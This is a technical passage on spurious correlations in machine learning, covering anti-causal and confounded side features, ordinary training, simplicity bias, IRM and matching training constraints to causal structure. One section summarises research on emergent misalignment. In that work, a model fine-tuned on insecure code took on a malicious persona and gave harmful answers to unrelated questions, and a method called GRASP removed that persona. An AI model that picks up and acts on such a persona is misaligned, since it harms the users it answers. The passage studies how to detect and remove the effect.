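Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample gives a more exact picture of a distribution but can't separate two explanations that generate the same distribution. A better test can't separate them either. Ni defines a causal fact as identified if it is the same in every model under consideration that fits the observed distribution. Finding one anti-causal model and one confounded model with the same observable distribution is therefore enough to show that the origin of a side feature is not identified.

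The small model supplies them. Write the two side features in terms of their ingredients:

- anti-causal: A₁ = Y + n = C + e + n
- confounded: A₂ = e + n

So A₁ = C + A₂. The anti-causal side feature is the confounded one with the core feature added.

In practice, C and A reach the model blended together, as pixels. Let the input be X = g(C, A), where the function g is unknown but invertible, so that the pixels determine C and A. Suppose that the anti-causal version is true:

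X = g(C, A₁) = g(C, C + A₂)

Now define a second function, h(c, a) = g(c, c + a). It is invertible as well: undo g to get c and c + a, then subtract. With this function,

X = h(C, A₂)

This is the confounded version with h in place of g, and it produces the same pixels and label for every case. Conversely, if the confounded version is true with some function g, then the anti-causal version with g(c, a − c) gives the same data. Since g is unknown, X and Y provide no evidence for one version over the other.

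Suppose a scan has two channels, the first showing C and the second showing C + e + n. The anti-causal and confounded accounts both fit every such scan perfectly. In the anti-causal account, the second channel records an effect of the diagnosis, such as a chest tube. In the confounded account, it shows a hospital's mark printed over an image of the lungs.

The proof uses no property of the distributions of C, e and n, so the shape of the noise can't help here, although it often does in other problems. Ni describes a method called LiNGAM, which recovers the direction of every arrow among *observed* variables if their relations are linear, their noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and no common cause is hidden. It works because fitting a relation backwards leaves errors that still depend on the predictor. A related technique, independent component analysis, could recover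 C, e and n here, up to order and scale, if the blending were linear and the noise not normal. But that wouldn't show which account is right, because both contain the same C, e and n and differ only in whether the side feature is e + n or C + e + n.

Collecting data from environments with different amounts of noise also doesn't help. The equation A₁ = C + A₂ holds for each case separately, whatever the variances are, and the same h works in every environment. If the variance of e rises from 1 to 4 in a second hospital, the variance of the second channel rises from 3 to 6 and its covariance with the label from 2 to 5 under both accounts. Changes in the averages or shapes of the distributions don't distinguish the accounts either.

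A change in how strongly the label affects A is different. If A₁ = bY + n, the second function has to be g(c, bc + a), which contains b, so no single function of this form works across environments where b differs. Such a change is an intervention on the mechanism that produces A, and interventions can distinguish the two structures.

The tests described above are consistent with this result. Computing the two correlations requires measuring C and A separately, and applying Kaur and colleagues' rule requires recording A, so neither test works from the blended input alone. SaCRL uses only the input, the label and the environment. If the small model's variables are observed only through an unknown blend, and the environments differ in their noise, SaCRL must return the same answer for both versions.

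The history of the data is so valuable because it can supply the knowledge of g that the proof assumes is missing. Someone who knows that technicians put the metal token in the corner of the film can crop that corner and measure the token by itself, which makes it a recorded variable like any other. A chest tube that crosses the lungs is harder to separate, and a general difference in image texture between two scanners is harder still.

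## What ordinary training picks up under each structure

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. The loss is calculated only from predictions and labels, without information about a feature's causal origin. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the trained model will use any feature that adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide. The causal origin still affects how much weight the core feature keeps and how badly the model does when the correlation changes.

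### The fitted predictors

In the small model, Y = C + e, and A is Y + n in the anti-causal version and e + n in the confounded one. If the loss is the average squared error, a model that uses only C predicts C and has a loss of 1, the variance of e. Adding A lowers the loss because A contains e in both versions.

In the confounded version, A is e plus an equal amount of noise, so the best estimate of e is A/2 and the fitted predictor is C + A/2. In the anti-causal version, A also contains C, which has to come out first. The best estimate of e is then (A − C)/2, which gives

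C + (A − C)/2 = C/2 + A/2

Both predictors miss Y by (e − n)/2, which has variance 0.5. The side feature halves the training error in both versions.

Suppose the model is used at a hospital where A varies as much as before but is independent of everything else. The anti-causal predictor misses Y by C/2 + e − A/2. A has variance 3 here, so the mean squared error is 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. The confounded predictor misses by e − A/2, and A has variance 2, so its error is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. Both errors are larger still if the link changes sign, so that A = −Y + n in the anti-causal case or A = −e + n in the confounded case.

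| | Anti-causal | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted predictor | C/2 + A/2 | C + A/2 |
| Training error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error when A becomes unrelated noise | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Error when A's link changes sign | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Error of a model that uses only C, in all three cases | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The anti-causal A does more damage because it displaces the core feature. A contains C, so the fitted model takes half of its information about C from A and half from C itself. When A fails, the model loses the half it took from A. The confounded A doesn't contain C, so C keeps its full weight of 1 and the model loses only its estimate of e.

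The displacement can be much larger than a half. In the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues, C and e both have variance σ², and the fitted weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on C and σ²/(σ² + 1) on A. Their two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so the weight on C falls to 1/11 and 1/21. It falls this far because A differs from the label by noise of variance only 1, while C differs from it by noise of variance σ². With the same variances in the confounded version, A gets the same weight as before, but C keeps a weight of 1. If A turns into unrelated noise at σ² = 10, the error is 35.6 in the anti-causal version and 19.1 in the confounded one, compared with 10 for a model that uses only C.

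Only someone who can measure C and A separately can see these weights. The earlier two-channel scan, with C in the first channel and C + e + n in the second, fits both causal accounts. The data are the same under either account, so ordinary training gives the same predictor, half the first channel plus half the second. If the second channel shows a chest tube, this predictor is C/2 + A/2. If it shows a hospital's mark printed over an image of the lungs, the second channel is C + A, and the predictor is C + A/2. The same network therefore loses the second channel's whole signal if the tube is removed, but keeps the part that comes from the lungs if the hospital's mark changes.

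Under selection by the earlier entry rule, which keeps only cases where A and Y roughly match, the best predictor within the dataset is again C/2 + A/2, with an error of 0.5. Its error is 1.5 outside the dataset, where A is unrelated to the other variables.

### When the core feature leaves nothing to add

For normally distributed variables, the weight on A is the covariance of A and Y given C, divided by the variance of A given C. The weight is 1/2 in both versions above and 0 whenever A is independent of Y given C, which holds if a common cause affects the label only through the core feature.

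In the earlier example of the clinic with elderly patients (C = U + m, A = U + n, Y = C + e), a model that reads the blood vessels exactly therefore gives the camera no weight.

Real models don't read the vessels exactly. Suppose that the model sees C + w, where w is reading noise and all five noise and cause terms have variance 1. The weights a on C + w and b on A then solve

3a + b = 2
a + 2b = 1

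which gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The camera is now useful because it says something about the age of the patients, and age helps to correct a misread image. The gain is tiny. Using the camera lowers the training error from 1.67 to 1.60, and it costs about as little when the correlation breaks, with an error of 1.76 if the camera becomes unrelated and 1.92 if its link changes sign. But ordinary training takes the gain anyway.

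If the reading noise has variance v instead of 1, the weight on the camera is v/(3 + 2v). This weight shrinks to 0 as the reading improves, so better images or a better network would fix the problem in this clinic. They would not fix it for the anti-causal and confounded features above, which got a weight of 1/2 even though the model received C without noise.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of reading noise in an experiment on images. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of images in two training environments, but in only 10% of test images. They created these correlations by selection, choosing which pairs of digit and colour to keep, and added no label noise, so the digit alone determines the label. Ordinary training got 47% of the test images wrong with 1,000 training images and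 8% wrong with 60,000. Colour helps a network predict the label only when the network misreads some of the digits.

### The coloured digits, anti-causal and confounded

Ordinary training does worse on the original coloured digits. Because of the flipped labels, even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time, while colour matches the label in 85% of the training images. The best possible rule for the pooled training distribution is to follow colour and ignore the digit, which gives 85% accuracy. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% in training, and the extra 2.4 points must come from memorised images. It reached only 17.1% in the test environment, where colour usually points to the wrong label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

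Ahuja and colleagues added a confounded variant, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of the two structures. D is 1 for digits from 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. F is a label flip that equals 1 for a quarter of the images. G is a colour flip that equals 1 with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

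- **Label:** Y = D ⊕ F
- **Anti-causal colour:** A = Y ⊕ G
- **Confounded colour:** A = F ⊕ G

This is the small model with ⊕ instead of +. The label flip F corresponds to e, and in the confounded variant it affects both the label and the colour. The table shows the percentage of test images that a small two-layer network misclassified, averaged over ten runs.

| Training images | Anti-causal, ordinary | Anti-causal, IRM | Confounded, ordinary | Confounded, IRM |
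|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 |

Ordinary training does worse than guessing in both variants at every sample size, and sixty times as much data barely helps. The theory predicts this, since Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for a family of linear models, ordinary training stays biased toward the side feature even with unlimited data, whether the feature is confounded or anti-causal.

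The IRM columns are harder to interpret. At 60,000 images, IRM approaches the 25% error of a perfect digit reader in the anti-causal variant, but its error in the confounded variant is 45%, only a little better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations from confounders are harder to mitigate and may need more samples. Their table makes this look doubtful, since IRM did slightly better on the confounded variant at 10,000 and 30,000 images and worse only at 60,000.

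A more basic problem is that, among the confounded images, colour and label are uncorrelated within each environment. Ahuja and colleagues report that the share of label-1 images with colour 0 is 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30 in the three environments, and they treat this as a varying correlation. They don't give the shares for label 0, which are the same. Digits from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9 make up nearly equal halves of the dataset, so D is close to a fair coin. Combining F with a fair coin by ⊕ makes the label independent of F, and therefore of colour. Only the overall frequency of each colour varies between environments.

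Colour helps predict the label only in combination with the digit. In the first training environment, the label agrees with the digit 96% of the time when the colour is 0, but only 25% of the time when it is 1. The best rule is therefore to predict the label the digit indicates when the colour is 0 and the opposite label when it is 1. This rule is right for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments and 10% of the test images, the same accuracies as "follow the colour" has in the anti-causal variant.

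Swapping the two colours on every digit from 5 to 9 turns the confounded dataset into the anti-causal one, because the new colour is D ⊕ F ⊕ G, which equals Y ⊕ G, the anti-causal colour. (Likewise, in the small model, adding C to the confounded side feature gave the anti-causal one.) The two datasets therefore contain the same information about the label and the environments. The gap at 60,000 images must come from how easily this network, with this training procedure, learns and unlearns a rule about colour compared with a rule about combinations of colour and digit, not from confounding itself.

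The variant also differs from the linear confounded model, where A and Y have a correlation of 0.50. The sum of C and e still correlates with e, but combining e with a fair coin by ⊕ gives a result that is independent of e. Anyone who screened the confounded images for features that correlate with the label would therefore pass colour as harmless, and a model trained in the ordinary way would then rely on colour and misclassify two thirds of the test images.

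Ahuja and colleagues' linear regressions point the opposite way from their interpretation of the image results. In the regressions, they measured the squared distance between the fitted weights and the correct ones, which put no weight on the side features. With 2,000 samples, ordinary training and IRM both had a distance of 0.07 under confounding. In the anti-causal case, the distance was 0.77 for ordinary training and 0.54 for IRM. The small model's distance from the correct weights (1 on C, 0 on A) is also larger in the anti-causal version, at 0.5 compared with 0.25 in the confounded one. The exact numbers depend on how strong the experimenters made each link, and they note that the bias under confounding happened to be very small in their set-up. Still, neither experiment supports a general rule that confounded features are harder to remove.

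### Which predictive feature a network learns first

Finding the predictor with the lowest loss often doesn't settle which feature a model will use, because two features both predict the label perfectly. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that the training loss gives the same gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) whether a model is learning the association or the causal relation, so the loss can't be used to direct training toward the causal relation. In the small model the problem is worse, because using A lowers the loss.

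When two features predict the labels equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration from 2020, in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images. One class had a handwritten 0 next to a photo of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 next to a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to get every label right. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photo for a different one didn't change their predictions. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the simpler feature simplicity bias.

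*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* updates that result. It repeated the task and examined the top-ranked components of trained networks, which it treats as their most important features. It found that the networks do generally detect the vehicle. A network can apparently contain a feature even when its predictions never seem to depend on it.

"Simple" is a vague word, and a toy example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes it more precise. The label y and the side feature a are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability α. A linear model sees two inputs, β_c·y and β_s·a, where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and side features. The side feature dominates learning if

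β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If the weights start at zero, the two sides of this inequality are proportional to gradient descent's first step along each input. With 90% agreement, the side feature needs to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to get the larger first step, even though the core feature always matches the label. With enough training, the weight would move back to the core feature, but few people train for that long.

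The same arithmetic gives different results for the two versions of the small model. When the weights start at zero, the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's covariance with the label. In the anti-causal version, the covariance is 1 for C and 2 for A, so the first step puts twice as much weight on A as on C. In the confounded version, both covariances are 1, so the first step gives the two features equal weight. The origin of the correlation affects learning here only through these covariances.

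#### A theorem about gradient descent

Linear models are easy to analyse but quite unlike neural networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result for a small two-layer neural network. Every input is a long list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it depends on whether they differ. The third number agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples for each small step.

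The network could reach perfect accuracy by learning XOR, and without the third number it would. But neither of the first two numbers says anything about the label on its own, while the third one does. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that training goes through three stages:

1. Very early on, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The weight on the third number then grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so it stays far behind.
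3. The network now gets nearly all the majority cases right by a wide margin, and such cases produce almost no gradient. The minority cases are too rare to make up for it, and the XOR feature stops growing.

As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, measured at the point where the same network would have learned XOR without the third number. The proof does not depend on why the third number agrees with the label, so it would apply equally if the label caused that number or if someone had selected the cases.

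The main limitation is that the minority share λ has to shrink faster than 1/log(d). For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In the simulations with a large enough minority, several neurons learn XOR later in training, and the network then classifies both groups correctly. It still retains the third number, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut. In the idealised calculation, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%. A few more counterexamples in the training data can therefore greatly shorten the time the shortcut dominates.

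#### The optimizer and the amount of data

The choice of optimizer also affects which features a network relies on. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer popular for its speed. In theory, SGD learns features one at a time, the strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. They tested this on images of handwritten digits by adding one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. They then showed the networks images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network relied mostly on the handwriting and the Muon network mostly on the pixel, although both had trained on identical data.

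Whether SGD is the safer choice depends on whether the strongest feature is the right one, because SGD learns that feature first. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed and Muon did better on plain digits.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of how the amount of data comes in. They treat learning as compression. A model has a fixed cost, the number of bits it takes to describe the model itself, and a cost per example, the number of bits it takes to correct its predictions. The learner picks whichever model has the lowest total. It therefore moves from a simple rule to a more accurate but more complicated one at about

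N = (extra bits to describe the complicated rule) / (bits it saves per example)

If a rule that reads the digit takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that reads the colour, and saves a tenth of a bit per image, the switch from colour to digit happens at 10,000 images.

To test this, Marty and colleagues added a colour and a watermark to each digit. The watermark came from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment, so a network could exploit it only by memorising the patterns. With more data, the networks moved from colour to digits when colour was the simpler but less accurate cue, and from digits to the watermark when the watermark was the more accurate cue. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually rather than in one jump, and the theory so far considers only models that each use a separate set of features.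 It therefore doesn't cover the fitted predictors C/2 + A/2 and C + A/2, which both use C and A.

The second result deserves more attention than the first because people often hope that a larger dataset will stop a model from relying on shortcuts. It will if the core feature is the most accurate predictor available. But if the side feature improves prediction, as the anti-causal and confounded A both do, more data makes the model more likely to use it.

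We can therefore expect a trained model to capture whatever is easy to learn when data are scarce, and nearly every feature that helps prediction on the training distribution when data are plentiful, including signs of which hospital an image came from. It will use the core feature alone only if the other features add no predictive information beyond it and the network can extract it accurately.

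### Fine-tuning a language model on curated data

Most people now adapt large models by fine-tuning pretrained ones on small, curated datasets. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the curation as a confounder. Its main example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The examples had come from a prompt asking for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. The curator's intent had determined both the task (insecure code) and a persona (malice), and the model learned both. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the broad misalignment didn't appear.

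Calling the link between the task and the persona a "correlation" stretches the word a little. Every example in the insecure-code dataset has both, so neither varies and there is no correlation to compute within the dataset. The two go together only by comparison with the wider world, where most people who write insecure code mean no harm. A dataset that includes only one combination could equally well be a case of selection.

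Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method looks for the persona in the weights. They use LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weight matrices alone and trains a small correction to each. The correction is roughly the sum of the pushes from all the training examples, and they assume three things about those pushes:

- The persona pushes in the same direction in every example, and only the size of the push varies.
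- The task is varied, so its average push spreads fairly evenly over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the source.
- The persona's push is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model didn't expect the two to go together.

If so, the persona should be the strongest single direction in the correction, which a standard matrix decomposition (the singular value decomposition) finds without any labels. Let s be the average size of the persona's push, t the size of the average task push, and r the number of directions the task spreads over. The match between the direction found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is at least

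1 − 2t/(s√r)

minus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. If the persona pushes five times as hard as the task and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. If the pushes are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. More data of the same kind won't repair this, since the number of examples doesn't appear in the formula.

The remedy, GRASP, repeats the fine-tuning from the start and removes the part of each gradient along the direction found. It leaves in place anything the pretrained model already represented along that direction. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% when incoherent answers were excluded. With GRASP, both figures were 0.0%, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of the test tasks, compared with 93.9% after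 ordinary fine-tuning.

The method did less well on a dataset of financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the posts leaned right politically. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP brought it down to 0.397, reversing more than half of the increase.

The theorem doesn't depend on the arrow from the curator to the persona. It requires only one consistent push that is stronger than a varied task, and an attribute that came from the task itself could also meet that condition. The decomposition can find what fine-tuning added most consistently, but it can't determine whether that addition belongs there. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether to remove it.

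## Choosing a training constraint, and the cost of the wrong one

Ordinary training uses a side feature whenever doing so lowers the loss. The usual remedy is to add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ · penalty

The penalty, weighted by λ, is zero if the model's representation satisfies a chosen independence, and it grows with the violation. The core feature C has to satisfy that independence, so that a strong penalty can remove the side feature A and leave C alone. Otherwise C is penalized too, and training shrinks C or mixes in some A to cancel the violation.

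### Turning a constraint into a penalty

Most methods enforce one of three constraints, where E is the environment.

| Constraint | What it requires | Methods that enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Representation independent of A (or of E) | MMD, CORAL, DANN |
| Conditional | The same, among cases with the same label | C-MMD, CDANN |
| Sufficiency | Label independent of E, given the representation | IRM, VREx |

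MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose A is either 0 or 1, and let k be a similarity score for two model outputs, near 1 if they almost coincide and near 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD² = (average k among cases with A = 0) + (average k among cases with A = 1) − 2 · (average k between the two groups)

If both groups have the same distribution, pairs from different groups are as similar as pairs from the same group, and the three terms cancel. With the usual bell-shaped k, they cancel only then. For the conditional constraint, one computes the quantity separately for each label and adds the results. CORAL is a related but cruder method that compares only covariances.

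DANN instead trains an adversarial network to predict the environment from the representation, while training the main network to make those predictions fail. CDANN does the same within each label.

IRM enforces a weaker form of the sufficiency constraint, since it requires only that one predictor be best in every environment. In the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues, C and the label noise e both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The distributions of C, of C given the label, and of the label given C all change between environments, so C violates all three constraints in their full form. But the best prediction of the label from C is C itself in both environments, so C passes IRM's test.

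The distance between the best predictors fitted in each environment does not work as a penalty for this constraint, as Arjovsky and colleagues explain. If the representation contains C and a scaled-down copy of A, such as A/1000, the fit gives the copy 1000 times the weight it would give A. The distance grows as A is scaled down further and drops to zero only when A is removed, so training in small steps would scale A up instead of removing it.

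Their solution multiplies the model's prediction f by a number w and checks the slope of the loss at w = 1. For squared error, the penalty in each environment is

(slope)² = 4 · (average of (Y − f) · f)²

The IRM penalty in an environment is zero if rescaling f there wouldn't help. Suppose that in the small model with an anti-causal side feature (Y = C + e and A = Y + n), e has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. A predictor that uses only A needs a weight of 2/3 in the first hospital and 5/6 in the second. A compromise weight of 0.75 gives slopes of 0.375 and −0.75, and a total penalty of 0.70. Predicting C gives a penalty of zero, and C is the only linear predictor that does so in both hospitals, apart from always predicting zero. The same is true in the confounded version, with A = e + n, so here IRM works without anyone knowing whether A is anti-causal or confounded.

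### Which structure calls for which constraint

Veitch and colleagues start from stress tests. Someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Let Z be the property that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. Counterfactual invariance means that the output of the predictor f stays the same whichever value Z takes:

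f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly. But we can check whether f satisfies the independences that counterfactual invariance implies, and Veitch and colleagues prove that these depend on the causal structure. Their results agree with the earlier table of independences for C. f must be independent of Z given the label, unless the input causes the label and confounding links Z to the label. In that case, f must be independent of Z without conditioning. If the input causes the label and selection links Z to the label, the result also requires that link to be "purely spurious".

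A link is purely spurious if, once Z and the rest of the input are known, the part of the input that Z affects gives no further information about the label. Product reviews can violate this condition. Suppose the label is whether readers found a review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's enthusiasm. Enthusiastic people may write longer, more detailed reviews that are more helpful, in which case enthusiasm affects the label through the text.

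None of these graphs has an arrow from the label to Z. The earlier table's row for that case comes from Kaur and colleagues.

The same theorem helps clarify an old dispute about fairness. If Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the marginal constraint is demographic parity and the conditional constraint is equalized odds, and the two generally conflict. A predictor that would treat each person the same if their sex were different has to satisfy one or the other, and the causal structure determines which. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether this is a sound ethical basis for choosing between them.

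Often the data include the environment but not the side feature. For this case, Wang and Veitch work out which constraint an invariant representation satisfies in each of their three families of graphs. In all three, the environment changes only the distribution of a hidden common cause.

| Family | Constraint, with respect to E | Is one predictor best in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the core feature | Conditional | Only if the labels are equally common everywhere |
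| Confounded outcome: the common cause affects the label directly | Marginal | Not without further assumptions |
| Confounded descendant: the common cause affects the label through the core feature | Sufficiency | Yes |

Their example of the anti-causal family is a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the photographs. The disease damages the blood vessels, so the label causes the core feature. (In the earlier example of the clinic with elderly patients, the vessels caused the diagnosis. The difference is again whether the label means the disease or the recorded diagnosis.)

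Constraints on the environment and on the side feature are not interchangeable, even if their formulas match. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews collected from several websites. A prediction may have to ignore the star rating, but there is no reason it should stay the same if the review had appeared on a different site.

### The wrong constraint in the small model

For normally distributed variables and linear predictors, independence means zero covariance, so we can calculate the effect of a mismatch by hand. Let f = aC + bA.

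Suppose first that A is confounded (A = e + n), so the marginal constraint is the right one. The covariance of f and A is 2b, so b must be 0, and the best remaining predictor is C.

The conditional constraint instead involves the covariance given Y, which is −1/2 for C and A, while A has variance 3/2 given Y. It therefore requires

−a/2 + 3b/2 = 0, or b = a/3

The constraint forces A into the model with a third of C's weight. C alone violates the constraint because C and A covary negatively given Y, and adding A/3 satisfies it. With the best overall scale, the predictor is 12C/11 + 4A/11.

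Now suppose A is anti-causal (A = Y + n). Given Y, the covariance of f and A is b, so the conditional constraint removes A and leaves C. The marginal constraint requires a + 3b = 0, which gives A a *negative* weight, a third the size of C's. The best predictor that satisfies this constraint is C/2 − A/6.

The table compares mean squared errors. As before, A can become independent noise with the same variance, or its link can change sign.

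| Data | Training method | Training error | A becomes unrelated | A's link changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Ordinary | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Confounded | Marginal (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confounded | Conditional (wrong) | 0.55 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| Anti-causal | Ordinary | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Anti-causal | Conditional (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anti-causal | Marginal (wrong) | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

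On confounded data, the wrong constraint has a training error of 0.55, close to that of ordinary training and well below the right constraint's 1.00. Anyone who compared the two constraints on held-out data from the same hospitals would therefore pick the wrong one. If the link then changes sign, its error is 2.00, the variance of the label, which is no better than always predicting the average.

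On anti-causal data, the wrong constraint is at least easy to notice, because it leaves an error of 1.83 out of 2, which means the model has lost almost all the signal. The errors in the last two columns are low only because the weight on A happens to be negative, which helps when A's link to the label weakens or reverses. If the label's effect on A doubles instead, so that A = 2Y + n, the error rises to 2.50.

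Imposing both constraints to be safe produces a model that predicts the same value for everyone, because in each version one constraint requires b = 0 and the other then requires a = 0.

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence among the core feature, the side features and the label holds across all the possible origins of a side feature. Any method that enforces a fixed independence therefore fails on some dataset, even if there is only one side feature. A companion theorem shows that if a predictor violates an independence that the core feature satisfies, its error changes in some environment where the link between A and the label is different.

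Their alternative, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), chooses the constraint for each dataset. The user draws the causal graph or states the origin of each side feature. For each recorded variable, the algorithm uses d-separation to find what to condition on so that the variable is independent of C. It then adds one MMD penalty per variable to the ordinary loss.

### Why IRM needs rebalanced labels

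IRM suits the confounded-descendant family, where the relation between the core feature and the label is the same everywhere. In the anti-causal family, that relation generally varies. In the earlier example, a patient with a cough had an 81% chance of having pneumonia in one hospital and a 9% chance in the other. No single predictor based on the cough is best in both hospitals, so IRM penalises relying on the cough, even though pneumonia produces coughs in the same way everywhere.

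Wang and Veitch demonstrate this on a simplified version of the coloured digits. The label is +1 or −1. A shape bit disagrees with the label 25% of the time. A colour bit disagrees with it 5% to 20% of the time in four training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. IRM solves this problem if both labels are equally common in every environment. Wang and Veitch changed only the label frequencies, setting the share of +1 labels to 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% in the four training environments.

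A shape bit of +1 then means a label of +1 with a probability of 25% in the first environment and 96% in the second. IRM no longer found the shape rule. Its scores, where a positive score means +1, were:

| | Colour +1 | Colour −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape +1 | 2.53 | −0.93 |
| Shape −1 | −0.08 | −3.19 |

This predictor answers +1 only if both bits are +1. It would be right in 42.5% of test cases, compared with 75% for shape alone.

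The repair is to weight the examples so that each label counts equally in every environment. In each environment, an example with label y gets the weight

(chosen share of label y) / (actual share of label y in that environment)

With these weights, the scores were between 1.08 and 1.16 when the shape bit was +1 and between −1.11 and −1.03 when it was −1, whatever the colour. These scores are close to ±1.10, the log-odds of 75%, so the model had learned to use shape and almost nothing else.

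But rebalancing is harmful if the shape causes the label. Wang and Veitch ran a second test in which the frequency of the shape bit varied and the label copied the shape. Plain IRM gave the correct scores of ±1.1, and the rebalanced version gave 0 for every input. Before weighting, shape and label agreed 75% of the time in all four environments. After weighting, they agreed 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so the weighting removed the stable relation that IRM relies on.

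Wang and Veitch point out that people who use IRM often rebalance the labels without reporting it. Rebalancing changes which causal structure the method suits, even though it looks like a harmless technical step. The problem doesn't show up in the original coloured digits because both labels are about equally common in every environment, so the data fit either structure.

### Tests on written reviews

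Veitch and colleagues tested the match between causal structure and training constraint on Amazon clothing reviews, using the language model BERT. In the first experiment, the label was whether a review gave at least four stars. For each review, they randomly chose one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to common words, so that "the" might become "thexxxxx". They then selected reviews so that the suffix predicted the label. A reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the conditional constraint is the right one.

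The stress test measured how often the predicted label changed when the suffixes were swapped. With the conditional penalty, the rate fell to 1.4%. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and reaching it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews. This loss of accuracy is a milder version of the loss in the small model, where the marginal constraint removed nearly all the signal from anti-causal data.

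The second experiment used a more natural side feature, the sentiment of the review, with the star rating standing in for it. There were two labels:

- **Helpfulness.** Readers judge a review by its text, so the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues arranged that 30% of positive and 70% of negative reviews counted as helpful. The marginal constraint should be right.
- **Product category.** The label is whether the product carries the tag "Clothing". The product influences what people write, so the label causes the text. They selected reviews to give the same 30% and 70% split. The conditional constraint should be right.

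They created the helpfulness split by making the number of votes a review needed to be labeled helpful depend on its star rating. The rating therefore affects the recorded label directly, with no hidden common cause. But the independences are the same as under confounding, so the test is still informative about the marginal constraint.

The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the task's causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the category task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive, much as it gave A a negative weight in the small model.

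Veitch and colleagues then changed the strength of the link between sentiment and label in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply as the link reversed, and in the helpfulness task it fell below chance. The matching penalty gave the best robustness in both tasks, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set.

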